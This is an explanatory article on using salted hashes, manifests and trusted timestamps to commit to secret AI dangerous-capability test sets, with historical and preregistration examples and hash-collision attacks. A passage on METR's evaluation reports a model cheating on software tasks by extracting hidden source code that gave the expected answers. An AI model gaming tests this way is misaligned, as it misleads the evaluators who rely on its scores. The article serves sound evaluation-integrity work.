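# Cryptographic commitments and timestamps for secret AI test sets

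## What a commitment to a secret test set is for

A cryptographic commitment to a test set is a short published string that fixes the test's contents without revealing them. Anyone who later receives the files can recompute the string and check whether it matches the published one. This matters for AI because some tests of dangerous capabilities contain material that is unsafe to publish, but governments, companies and the public still have to rely on the scores.

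A dangerous-capability test measures how far an AI model could help someone cause serious harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists subjects for these tests, including cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, as well as manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy. Many of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed lists of questions or tasks (the items) with an answer key and a rule for scoring a model's answers. Several leading AI companies publish the scores in reports on their new models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues observe in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for such reports, that the companies use the scores to support important claims about risk.

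Some test items are hazardous in themselves. A question about the missing step in a harmful procedure reveals that the step matters, and the answer key gives the step itself. Other items are harmless to read but would lose their value if published, because models train on much of the internet and the questions would enter their training data before the test. This is called contamination. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, cites a case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones.

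Developers therefore use both public and private tests. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) sorts the company's tests of biological and chemical knowledge into three columns: public benchmarks, private tests of dual-use skills (those with both peaceful and harmful applications), and private tests of workflows that map directly to harmful biological agents or to deliberate stand-ins for them.

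### What a reader of the score cannot check

An outsider can download the questions in a public test and repeat the run, but can't do this with a private test. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a score on all 408 questions of a public chemistry benchmark and states that the team used a version-pinned snapshot, so an outsider knows which questions to download.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three model reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the questions asked for simple facts or for reasoning and planning. None of the three reports printed an example from any of its chemical or biological benchmarks.

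The name of a test doesn't always identify the exact questions a model was given. Reed and colleagues note that two of the reports used an early variant of the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions differed slightly from the final set. The answer format also varied. OpenAI's models o1 and o3 both scored 59% when OpenAI asked for a single correct choice. When SecureBio, the test's author, later asked for every correct choice, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, a difference that had not appeared in the easier version.

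Secrecy also keeps other researchers from repeating the work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists among its limitations that its evaluators could not access the more hazardous private datasets, so they used substitute measures.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body. This helps a good deal, but if the institute first sees the test items in September, it cannot tell from the files alone whether they are the same items the developer had in March. If the developer published a commitment in March, the institute can check the files against it.

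### The parties and their disputes

Four parties have a stake in the score. The test author is the person or body that writes and holds the secret items. The developer is the company whose model is tested, and is sometimes also the test author. An auditor is an outside party whom the test author allows to see some or all of the material and report on it. The public sees the score and the commitment.

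The *Singapore Consensus* describes ideal testing as double-blind, meaning that the evaluator would have no direct access to the model's parameters and the developer would not know exactly which evaluations were run. Even the developer would then have to trust the evaluator about the test items.

There are ordinary reasons to withhold that trust. Truong and colleagues point out that private bodies that write and run a benchmark, and also sell services to the companies they test, may shape the benchmark in their clients' favour. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars.

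Suppose a test has 200 items, and the parties agreed beforehand to treat any score below 60% as evidence that a model lacks the capability. A model answers 124 items correctly, or 62%. If the author then drops 12 items that the model got right, the score falls to 112 out of 188, or 59.6%. If the author instead replaces five items that the model got right with harder ones that it fails, or changes the answer key so that five right answers count as wrong, the score falls to 119 out of 200, or 59.5%. Any of these changes could have a legitimate reason, such as a flawed question or an ambiguous key, and a reader who has never seen the items cannot tell whether the author was fixing the test or manipulating the score.

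A developer may also suspect the test's author. An author who wants attention for a warning has a motive to inflate the score, and a developer who can't see the test items may well ask for proof that nobody did.

A commitment made before the test can settle these disputes if it covers the answer key and the scoring rule as well as the items. To open the commitment, the author has to produce the original material. The commitment can also cover the 60% line. McCaslin and colleagues want every report to state whether its authors set such thresholds before or after the run, and a commitment lets a checker test that statement.

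### From anagrams to digests

Scientists used the same method long before computers. In 1676 Robert Hooke published the anagram *ceiiinosssttuv* to establish his priority in a discovery, according to MacTutor's *Quotations Robert Hooke*. This put his claim on record but kept it secret while he worked. Two years later he revealed the solution, *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"), now known as Hooke's law of springs.

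In 1610, Galileo used anagrams to record discoveries before revealing them. When he saw what looked like a companion on each side of Saturn, he sent Kepler and others the string *smaismrmilmepoetaleumibunenugttauiras*. MathPages, a mathematics website, describes this as a way to secure priority before he was ready to disclose the discovery. Rutgers' *Galileo Galilei's Anagram* recounts that he hid the phases of Venus in a Latin anagram that December and promised to unscramble it later.

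An anagram makes a poor commitment, however. Galileo's letters spell a sentence about Saturn's triple form. According to Futility Closet's *Lo!* (2008), Kepler rearranged them into a greeting to the twin "children of Mars" and took it as news of two Martian moons. If one string yields two messages, its author can choose between them once the facts are known. A commitment is *binding* if the committer cannot later open it to a different file.

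The letters also reveal information about the message. Hooke's fourteen letters have about 1.2 billion distinct orderings, few of which are Latin, so a patient rival could make progress toward decoding it. A commitment is *hiding* if it reveals nothing useful about the file.

The computer-science magazine cs4fn describes another loophole, in which an astronomer could ignore the anagram for a discovery that turned out to be wrong and explain only those for discoveries that held up. Better cryptography does not close this loophole, because a test author can still publish several commitments and open the most convenient one.

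Modern schemes replace the anagram with a *hash function*, a public function that turns any file into a short string of fixed length, called the *digest*. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a digest of 64 characters. The digest of the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. Adding a full stop at the end changes the whole digest, which then begins ef537f25. Nobody has found two different files with the same SHA-256 digest.

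A forecaster can use a digest to make a sealed prediction. She writes the winner of an election in a file, adds a long random value (a salt), computes the digest of the two together and posts it. The posted digest is her *commitment*. If she left out the salt, anyone could hash each candidate's name and see which digest matched. After the vote she hands over the file and the salt, which is called the *opening*, or reveal. If a newspaper printed the digest on the morning of the election, every surviving copy is a simple *trusted timestamp*, which is evidence from someone other than the committer that the digest existed by a stated time.

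*PrivaDE* (2025), a paper on data marketplaces, gives the standard notation for commitments. Leaving out the public settings, Commit(m) → (com, r) takes a secret message m and returns the public commitment com and the randomness r. Open(com; m, r) → 0 or 1 returns 1 if m and r match com. For a salted hash, r is the salt, and a checker runs Open by recomputing the digest and comparing it with com.

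### The procedure in six steps

The invented test of 200 items can now go through the whole procedure.

1. Freeze. On 2 March the test author puts the 200 items, the answer key, the scoring rule and the 60% threshold into one file and stops editing. Any later correction makes a new version, with a commitment of its own.

2. Hash. The author adds a salt, computes the SHA-256 digest and publishes it. Call it D. The file and the salt go into safe storage, since an author who loses either can never open the commitment.

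3. Date. The author sends D to an outside timestamping service, which returns a signed statement that D existed by 14:00 on 3 March. Call that time T. The service receives 64 characters and learns nothing about the items.

4. Test. On 10 March the developer's model answers the items under agreed conditions.

5. Report. The developer publishes the result, 124 out of 200, together with D and the timestamp. McCaslin and colleagues ask for the number of items run as well as the number in the full test, which here is 200 in both cases.

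6. Open. In September the author gives the file and the salt to an auditor, under terms that may forbid copying. The auditor recomputes the digest, compares it with D and checks the timestamp.

If one comma in one item has changed since March, the comparison fails. The auditor cannot tell from the failure what changed or whether anyone meant harm, and re-saving the file in another format would also cause it. If the author had secretly cut the set to 188 items, the shorter file would not match D, and the auditor could find the missing 12 in the original file.

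An author can also prepare to open only some of the test items. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes an earlier system, TRUCE, which commits to each item separately and then opens only those an auditor samples.

*MedPhysBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical physics calculations, shows the early steps on harmless material. It keeps 1,200 test items hidden and prints a SHA-256 commitment in the paper, computed from the items' sorted identifiers and a hash of each item's parameters (the values that define the question). The wording of the questions and the grading program are in separate software packages with their own published digests. A reader who kept only the commitment printed in the paper could not rule out a change in wording, so it is useful to check exactly which files went into any commitment.

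Hashing has also served a different purpose in this field. *Hashmarks* (2023) proposed a protocol for testing sensitive capabilities without disclosing the reference answers, but acknowledged that the protocol was an imperfect balance between checking knowledge and spreading it.

### What a successful check proves

The auditor in September can state the following: a file identical to this one, bit for bit, existed by time T.

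The statement depends on a sound hash function, meaning that nobody can construct two files with the same digest, and on genuine evidence for the date. Given both, the auditor knows that the author did not write or trim this file in response to the March results, because T came a week before the model was given its first item. If the author had obtained the timestamp on 15 March, the same match would not rule this out. T is only the latest date on which the file could have been created, and the file may be years older.

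The guarantee does not extend to who wrote the file. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) recommends a binding, hiding and independently timestamped commitment for a related kind of dispute, over the ownership of a model, and warns that the procedure is no cryptographic proof of authorship. For a secret test set, a successful check leaves these claims unproven:

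- Authorship: anyone with a copy of the file could have made the commitment.
- Quality: a set full of ambiguous questions and wrong keys hashes as well as a careful one.
- Relevance: a high score may say little about a model's ability to help with real harm.
- Secrecy: the items may have leaked, or entered a model's training data, before or after T.
- Use in the test: the model may have answered other items than the ones in the file.

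## Freezing the test set and its scoring rules

A digest of the questions fixes only the questions. The score also depends on the scoring rules, and if the testers choose those after seeing the answers, they can draw very different conclusions from the same run.

When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the result depended on how it scored cheating. METR measures a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. The model often cheated, in one task by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. When METR counted such attempts as failures, which is its standard method, the time horizon was about 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR published all three figures and regards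 none of them as robust.

The grading method can also change a score. In *MemStrata*, Yadav (2026) tested a company's memory system for chatbots on 1,540 questions about long conversations and used GPT-5.5 to grade the answers. It accepted 78.25% of the answers when given only a reference answer, and 90.91% of the same answers when it could also read the conversation. Yadav reports both results and prefers the second method, but no comparison with human graders has settled which is more accurate.

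### One run, seven scores

In the same invented example of 200 items and a 60% threshold, every question and answer stays unchanged, and the model makes three attempts at each item. It solves 88 items on all three attempts, 29 on exactly two, 40 on exactly one and 43 on none. Its first attempts give 124 correct answers, as before. The log shows that the model copied nine of those 124 answers from a file the testers had left accessible, and that 16 of the 76 failed first attempts were refusals.

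| Counting rule | Solved | Score | Against the 60% line |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 124 of 200 | 62.0% | above |
| At least one success in three | 157 of 200 | 78.5% | above |
| At least two successes in three | 117 of 200 | 58.5% | below |
| Three successes in three | 88 of 200 | 44.0% | below |
| First attempt, copied answers count as failures | 115 of 200 | 57.5% | below |
| First attempt, copied items dropped | 115 of 191 | 60.2% | above |
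| First attempt, refused items dropped | 124 of 184 | 67.4% | above |

Each of these rules is defensible, but choosing one after seeing the results table is a problem. Accepting one success makes sense because a person bent on harm can ask the same question three times. Requiring two successes guards against lucky guesses. Dropping refused items can be fair because a refusal is weak evidence of what the model knows.

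Guessing makes the number of attempts matter even more. If a model solves an item with probability p on each independent attempt, it solves the item at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. On questions with four options, a model that guesses at random gets 25% right with one attempt. With three attempts, it gets 57.8% right at least once, which is almost enough to reach the threshold.

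### What the manifest covers

Committing to a manifest fixes every file and rule that determines the score. The manifest lists them all, with a digest for each file. If a file later fails to match its digest, the auditor can tell which one it is, whereas a single digest of everything combined into one large file would show only that something had changed.

The manifest starts with the items, the answer key and the rubric (the instructions for marking free-text answers). If a model does the marking, the manifest also needs the grader's exact version and prompt. *Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark of what language models know and don't know, hashed its data, prompts and grader before scoring on its test questions, along with the software that ran the test and the code that combined the results. It accepted a results file only if the file had the right dataset hash and covered exactly the right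 questions.

The test set's author cannot freeze a grader that runs on someone else's servers, but can name it in the manifest and keep all its verdicts. Yadav identifies the models on his own machine by digest, because a name can later point to a different file. He acknowledges that a hosted model's name does not prove what the provider runs. When he repeated identical requests, 1.5 to 2.3% of the labels changed. On 200 items that would be three to five labels, and five could push our model below the 60% line.

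The next entries record the prompt, the tools the model may use, its time limit and its sampling settings, which control how much its answers vary. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, show why these belong in the manifest. They gave models 100 pairs of food diaries and asked on which of two days each person had eaten fewer calories. The second day was correct in 49% of the pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it in 47.9% to 62.9% of its valid answers, depending on the prompt and settings.

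The number of attempts and the exclusion rule should also be fixed in advance, in enough detail to leave little to decide when the test is run. Thomas and colleagues, for example, allow one rerun of an answer that their software cannot read, drop the answer if it is still unreadable, and exclude a model if more than half of its answers are unreadable.

For the danger threshold, McCaslin and colleagues ask authors to state in their report which results would have changed its conclusion. The report gets full credit only if the authors also state whether they registered that interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

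The last thing to freeze is the analysis, including the weights used in any average. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026), a study of when a model can safely stop reasoning, gives equal weight to each combination of model, benchmark and random seed. One of its benchmarks has 100 development problems per seed and another has six, so pooling the problems would have let the larger benchmark dominate the result.

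A short manifest for a harmless quiz about planets might look like this, with placeholders for the digests:

```
{
  "analysis": "share of items solved, all items weighted equally",
  "answer_key": {"file": "key.json", "sha256": "<digest>"},
  "attempts_per_item": 1,
  "danger_threshold": "60% or more",
  "encoding": "rules in encoding.txt, sha256 <digest>",
  "exclusions": "none; refusals, timeouts, copied answers fail",
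  "grader": {"model": "example-grader-1.2", "prompt": "<digest>"},
  "items": {"count": 200, "file": "items.json", "sha256": "<digest>"},
  "rubric": {"file": "rubric.txt", "sha256": "<digest>"},
  "settings": "prompt.txt, sha256 <digest>; 10 minutes per item",
  "test": "planets-quiz",
  "tools": ["calculator"],
  "version": 1
}
```

Under this manifest, the run in the table scores 115 out of 200, or 57.5%. The developer may still report the other six figures, but not as the headline score.

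Most of these rules are safe to publish in plain words. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes sealed exams for language models, with the rules, budgets and scoring made public in advance and the problems kept secret until scoring begins. Readers who know the rules can check the developer's report against them without waiting for the opening. The items, key and rubric of a dangerous-capability test stay sealed. The test's author may want to seal the threshold too, since a developer who knows it also knows how low a score must be to stay under it.

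### Canonical encoding

A hash function works on bytes, and a computer can store the same content as different bytes. Here is one entry from the quiz's answer key, written in three ways:

```
{"id":"q001","key":"Mercury"}
{"id": "q001", "key": "Mercury"}
{"key":"Mercury","id":"q001"}
```

A program that reads JSON, a common format for structured data, gets the same identifier and answer from each of the three lines. The lines still have different digests because their bytes differ. The first line has 29 bytes, the second has 32 because of three added spaces, and the third has the same 29 bytes as the first in a different order.

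Some differences don't show on the screen. Windows programs often end a line with two bytes where Linux programs use one. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, the é in "Poincaré" takes two bytes as a single character and three as an e followed by an accent. Latin-1, an older encoding, uses one byte.

An honest opening can therefore fail. Suppose the test author exports the items from a database in March and commits to the file. In September the author exports them again for the auditor, using a newer version of the software that puts a space after every colon. The wording of all 200 items is unchanged, but the digest does not match.

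A *canonical encoding* is a fixed rule for turning content into bytes, so that the same content always gives the same digest. For the quiz it could require:

- UTF-8, with each accented letter as a single character
- fields in alphabetical order and items in order of their identifiers
- no spaces or line breaks outside quoted text
- one way to write each number (0.6, never 0.60)

The rule should not alter spaces inside the quoted text. In Python, indentation changes what a program does, so removing it could give two different coding questions the same digest.

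The author should also keep a copy of the original bytes. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes recording two hashes for each grant application, one of the original document and one of its canonical form. The design also hashes the grader's full input, which consists of the instructions, the rubric and the canonical application joined together.

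*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a replication of a robotics study, had a similar mishap. Its authors recorded their decision rules in git, which tracks versions of files and labels each saved version with a hash. They later rewrote the project's history, which changed the hashes of two versions that the paper cites. Readers can still find the earliest rules by the description attached to each version, but descriptions don't provide the assurance of a matching hash.

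### Correcting a faulty item

Test authors find mistakes after they have committed, and a commitment should not stop them from correcting a wrong answer key. They leave version 1 unchanged and create version 2 with its own manifest, commitment and date. The new manifest gives the digest of the old one and lists the items that changed. They also publish the reason for the change without revealing anything hazardous. A statement such as "the key for item 57 named the wrong option" is enough.

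Suppose that after the run a chemist finds five wrong answers in the key, all on items the model had apparently solved. The score drops from 62% on version 1 to 59.5% on version 2, crossing the threshold, so the developer has to report both scores, and an auditor with access to the five items should check whether the chemist was right. If the author had committed to version 2 before the run, version 2 could have replaced version 1. The manifest can settle this in advance with a rule that the headline score uses the last version dated before the run.

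*MedPhysBench* gives an example on harmless material. After the test runs, its author compared the questions on radiation shielding with the professional report they rely on, and found that the questions misstated one point and left another open. Of the nine answers marked wrong across the four best models, five contained real errors and four had followed the report. The author kept the frozen grading for the published scores and reported the effect of the two faults separately.

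### The record in medicine and psychology

Clinical trials have used something like a public manifest for years. Before a trial starts, researchers enter the outcomes they plan to measure in a time-stamped public registry. The law requires this in the United States and many other places. Reporting different outcomes later without saying so is called *outcome switching*, and it is the medical equivalent of choosing a row from the table above.

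Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. For each trial, they took the planned outcomes from a protocol or registry entry dated before the trial started and looked for each one in the published paper. They counted a change as correct reporting if the paper declared it.

The papers correctly reported 76% of the 97 primary outcomes, the main results the trials set out to measure, and 55% of the 818 secondary ones. They also added 365 new outcomes without declaring them, about 5.4 per trial. Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials with discrepancies, and the journals published 23 of the letters. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected every letter they received. The *New England Journal* argued that interested readers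 could compare the documents themselves, a comparison that took the researchers between one and seven hours per trial.

So registration did not stop researchers from switching outcomes, although it did let outsiders catch them. The study had no comparison group of unregistered trials, so we can't tell from it whether registration made switching less common. The problem has persisted. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found a major discrepancy in 76 of 285 registered trials in gastroenterology and hepatology, most often a change in when the researchers measured the outcome.

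Psychologists have found mixed results when comparing studies with and without preregistration. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 others and found that the preregistered ones did not have a lower share of positive results, smaller effects or fewer statistical errors. In *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, 81% of the preregistered studies reported a significant result, against 97% of the rest. But that review included only 26 preregistered studies, and researchers who choose to preregister may be more careful to begin with.

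This may be partly because researchers register a plan and then depart from it. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that only 28% of the papers in its small sample had kept to the plan or disclosed every change. The review cites an earlier study of papers in *Psychological Science*, where the figure was 18% and undisclosed changes were most common in the analysis and the exclusion criteria.

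Comparing digests takes seconds, but it shows only that the manifest is unchanged. Someone still has to check the developer's report against each rule in the manifest. If the rules are sealed along with the items, only the auditor can do this, so the agreement with the auditor should explicitly require it.

### Registering AI experiments before they run

AI researchers have begun to adopt preregistration. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a checklist for reporting AI tests, asks evaluators to register or commit to their methods, thresholds and decision rules before the run, and to say which deviations they allow. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* fixed three pass marks in advance, promised not to relax them, and reports that no candidate rule met the strictest one. Its authors hashed the plan in their own repository but did not deposit it with a third party, so readers have to trust them about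 the timing. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026), a study of automated manuscript scoring, relies on the time its plan reached a public server, because authors can forge the dates in their own files.

A researcher can run an experiment on an available language model twenty times in an afternoon and then register the version that worked, which isn't possible with a clinical trial. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose registering the whole experiment and running it on the first eligible model released after registration. They tested this on two tasks where they knew the true answer. In 49 of 67 cases where a particular prompt and setting had produced a false result on one model, the false result disappeared on the next model.

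They also followed their own rule, registering the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the next eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Six of seven false results failed to carry over. Some of the original results were probably luck. On the diary task, the authors counted anything from 53% upwards as a false result, and with 100 pairs a true 50% will often come out at 53% by chance. This hardly counts against the protocol, which catches lucky results as well as engineered ones. A test author can get the same protection by committing to the manifest before anyone runs the items on the model being tested.

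*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) sets out the Discovery Certification Protocol, which tests claims that an AI research agent has discovered something. The claimant first registers the task, the model, its tools and budget, the rules for selecting a result and stopping, and the statistical analysis. The result must then beat a baseline on sealed data by a registered margin. Next, fresh agents try to reach the same score from the same starting information, but without the history of the original run. If any succeeds, the claim fails. An optional third stage measures how much the agent gained from the feedback on its experiments.

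The registration also fixes the number of fresh attempts, because "no agent succeeded" means little without it. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the upper bound on the chance of success is 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted risk of error. With α at 1%, the bound is 14.2% after 30 failures and 4.7% after 96. The same formula applies to a dangerous-capability test in which the model never completes the task. The record includes every attempt that starts, even those that time out. If an agent produces several candidates and keeps the best, the whole search counts as one attempt.

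Ning and colleagues also had to amend their rules. In an audit using dry-bean data, one of the 96 fresh agents created an extra file in a reserved folder, which made the verdict "inconclusive" under the original rules. After the scoring, the researchers reclassified such files as ordinary errors, which changed the verdict to "pass". They print both verdicts and label the second exploratory. In another audit, they changed the rule on timeouts before the affected scores came in, and the verdict stayed the same.

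Two audits on real data passed the second stage under the registered rules, with no successes in 96 attempts each, but the researchers ran and checked all the audits themselves. Under their protocol, an independent authority should hold the sealed test and countersign the record, but none has yet signed one.

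## Computing a hash that fixes the items and hides them

When the manifest is final, the test author draws a random salt and computes the commitment:

C = H(salt || manifest)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The two bars mean that the bytes of the manifest follow directly after the bytes of the salt. The auditor has to join them in the same order to reproduce C.

The manifest needs a canonical encoding, and the salt needs a fixed length. Suppose an author hashes the salt `k7q1` followed by the manifest `20 items`, so the input is `k7q120 items`. The author could later claim that the salt was `k7q` and the manifest was `120 items`, and the digest would still match because the bytes are the same. If every salt must have exactly four characters, only the original reading is possible. A real salt should be 32 bytes long and come from a cryptographically secure random number generator.

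Developers and auditors should also receive the same C, as *TRUCE* (2024) requires, so that the author can't show the auditors one test set and run another.

### Why binding needs collision resistance

NIST's *Hash Functions*, a reference page from the US standards agency, lists three properties that a sound hash function should have:

- Preimage resistance: given a randomly chosen digest, nobody can feasibly find a file that produces it.
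- Second-preimage resistance: given one file, nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same digest.
- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same digest.

Second-preimage resistance stops an outsider from forging a test set to match somebody else's commitment. Binding requires the stronger property of collision resistance, because the test author writes the files and could otherwise prepare two test sets with the same hash before publishing anything.

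Finding two files with the same digest is much easier for the author, who can choose both, than for an outsider who has to match an existing file. Suppose the author publishes only the first eight characters of a SHA-256 digest, which have about 4.3 billion possible values. An outsider would need about 4.3 billion attempts to find a second file that matches. The author instead writes an easy test and a hard one, and finds 16 places in each where she can add or drop a comma without changing the meaning. This gives 2^16, or 65,536, versions of each test, and about 4.3 billion ways to pair an easy version with a hard one. After computing only 131,072 digests, she has a 63% chance that at least one pair matches. If one does, she publishes the shared value, runs the test and reveals whichever version gives the result she wants. She could also vary the salt instead of the commas, since she picks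 it and every new salt gives a new digest.

Finding a collision, meaning two inputs with the same n-bit digest, generally takes about 2^(n/2) attempts, while finding an input that matches a given digest takes about 2^n. The next table gives NIST's figures for three functions, converted into numbers of hash computations.

| Hash function | Digest length | Collision | Preimage | Second preimage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
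| SHA-256 | 32 bytes | 2^128 | 2^256 | up to 2^256 |
| SHA3-224 | 28 bytes | 2^112 | 2^224 | 2^224 |
| SHA3-512 | 64 bytes | 2^256 | 2^512 | 2^512 |

The collision column shows how binding a commitment is. Its smallest entry is 2^112 hashes, which would take a billion machines about 16 million years if each computed ten billion hashes a second. Any of the three functions is therefore strong enough for a test set, and SHA-256 is the usual choice because almost every computer already has it.

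The second-preimage figure for SHA-256 falls slightly as files get longer, because a longer file gives an attacker more intermediate values to match. NIST's formula gives 2^242 for a file of one mebibyte (about a million bytes), a reduction that makes no practical difference.

### Dishonest predictions

On 30 November 2007, three cryptographers published a digest and announced that it committed them to a prediction of the winner of the 2008 US presidential election. They wrote that they had made the prediction with a Sony PlayStation 3 and would release the matching document after the vote. *PlayStation 3 used to predict next US president* (2007), a notice from CWI, the Amsterdam institute where one of them worked, said they were keeping the prediction secret to avoid influencing the public debate.

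In *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) also explained that they had prepared twelve PDF files with the same digest. Each file named a different winner, including Barack Obama, John McCain, Paris Hilton and Oprah Winfrey. After the election, they could have released the file naming the actual winner and discarded the rest.

The weakness was in MD5, an older hash function with a 128-bit digest. MD5 processes a file in blocks and updates an internal state after each one, and the last state is the digest. If two files reach the same state at the same point and have identical bytes after it, their digests are equal. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and her co-authors had shown how to find such collisions, but only between files that were identical apart from a few random-looking bytes. Stevens and colleagues extended the method to any two files.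 They added a short run of random-looking bytes to each file, computed so that both files reached the same state, and hid these bytes in an invisible image.

They merged the twelve files in pairs, then merged the pairs, until all of them shared one state. Each merger requires one collision, so twelve files required eleven. They had started with eight files and seven collisions, then added four more candidates, including Al Gore, after the announcement that he shared the 2007 Nobel Peace Prize. They kept all the earlier work. A single collision took less than two days on one PlayStation and one ordinary computer.

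Even a bit-by-bit inspection of the released file would not have exposed the trick, because each file contained only one candidate's name and no sign of the other eleven. A digital signature on one file was valid for all twelve because it covered only the digest, and a signed timestamp would have had the same flaw. A test author who used MD5 could prepare twelve test sets of different difficulty in the same way, have their shared digest timestamped before the run, and then reveal whichever set gave a convenient score.

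The PlayStation trick works only if the right answer is among the files prepared in advance. Kelsey and Kohno (2005), in *Herding Hash Functions and the Nostradamus Attack*, had already described a more powerful attack, in which the cheat writes the prediction after the event. She first builds a tree of collisions that leads from a huge number of intermediate states to a single digest, which she publishes. After the event, she writes down what happened and tries random blocks after the text until one produces a state in her tree. The tree then supplies the remaining bytes. Kelsey and Kohno call this *herding* because the attacker steers any beginning to a digest she has already published.

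With more starting states, the tree takes more computation to build, but a state is easier to hit. With 2^k starting states and an n-bit digest, building the tree takes roughly 2^((n+k)/2) computations and hitting a state takes about 2^(n−k). The two are equal when k is a third of n. For a sound 256-bit hash function, each then takes about 2^171 computations, which is more than anyone can perform. If collisions are easy to find, however, the tree is easy to build, and the attacker can make it much larger. Kelsey and Kohno conclude that a hash function open to collision-finding cannot, in general, be used to prove that someone knew a secret.

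Herding requires random-looking bytes at the end of the file, which is a minor reason to put the salt first. A long salt at the end could hide those bytes without arousing suspicion. If the salt comes first, they have to go in the manifest, where a strict canonical encoding leaves little room for them.

Neither MD5 nor SHA-1, its successor in many systems, is acceptable for a commitment made today. NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013. SHA-1's preimage strength is still 160 bits, so nobody can work backwards from a digest, but that doesn't stop a test set's author from preparing two versions with the same digest.

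SHA-256 is still secure, though attacks on weakened versions have improved quickly this year. The full function performs 64 steps on each block, and researchers measure progress by how many steps they can break. The best collision attack reached 31 steps in 2013 and advanced no further until *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended it to 37. That attack is theoretical: it needs less computation than a general search, but still far too much to run. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) then made attacks on 35 steps practical. A follow-up preprint in June, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (2026), puts the complexity at 2^58.1 for 36 steps, which is feasible, and at 2^104.3 for 38. Its method gave no effective attack on SHA-256 at 39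 steps.

That leaves a wide margin for a test set whose author plans to open it within a few years. An author who wants a wider margin can publish two commitments to the same manifest, one with SHA-256 and one with SHA3-256, which differ in internal design. To cheat, she would then need two different files that collide under both functions. Commitments that must last for decades also need renewal, which belongs with the evidence for their date.

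### Guessing the contents

Preimage resistance is defined for a randomly chosen digest, so it doesn't protect a file whose contents someone can guess. A short answer key is very easy to guess.

An answer key to 20 questions with four options each has 4^20 possible versions, or about 1.1 trillion. If the author publishes the key's plain SHA-256 digest, a machine that computes ten billion hashes a second can try every version in about 110 seconds, and finds the right one in about 55 seconds on average. This works even if SHA-256 has no flaws, because the guesser only hashes each possible key and compares the result with the published digest.

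An unsalted digest can also confirm a leak. If a document that looks like a stolen test on dangerous chemistry circulates online, anyone who finds it can hash it, and a match with the published digest proves it is genuine. A hostile reader then knows that experts wrote and checked the answers.

With a secret 256-bit salt in front of the file, the guesser must also find the salt. Testing just one of the trillion keys would require trying up to 2^256 salts, which would take the same machine about 4 × 10^59 years.

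Even with unlimited computing power, she could not identify the correct key. There are as many possible salts as possible digests, so each wrong key also produces C with about one salt on average. If SHA-256 behaves like a random function, about 700 billion of the 1.1 trillion keys would produce C with some salt, and she could not tell which of them was correct.

The same arithmetic limits binding, because an author with unlimited computing power could also find those salts and open C to a key of her choice. No commitment can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. If only one file fits C, someone with unlimited computing power can find it, and if several files fit, an author with that much power can choose among them. In practice, neither the author nor anyone trying to uncover the file has nearly that much power.

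The salt protects the file only if it is long, secret and new:

- A 32-bit salt has 4.3 billion values, so a guesser can check one suspected file against all of them in less than half a second.
- Suppose an auditor has opened version 1 of a key and knows its salt. The author then corrects five answers, names the five items in a public notice, and uses the same salt for version 2. Each corrected answer is one of the three other options, so there are only 3^5, or 243, possible new keys.

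The planet quiz in the previous section has another weakness, which is that its manifest lists plain digests of the items and the answer key. C protects them as long as the manifest stays secret, but an author may want to publish the manifest so that everyone can read the rules. Anyone could then guess the answer key, hash each guess, and compare the result with the listed digest. Each sealed file therefore needs its own salt, and the manifest should list H(file salt || file) instead of the plain digest.

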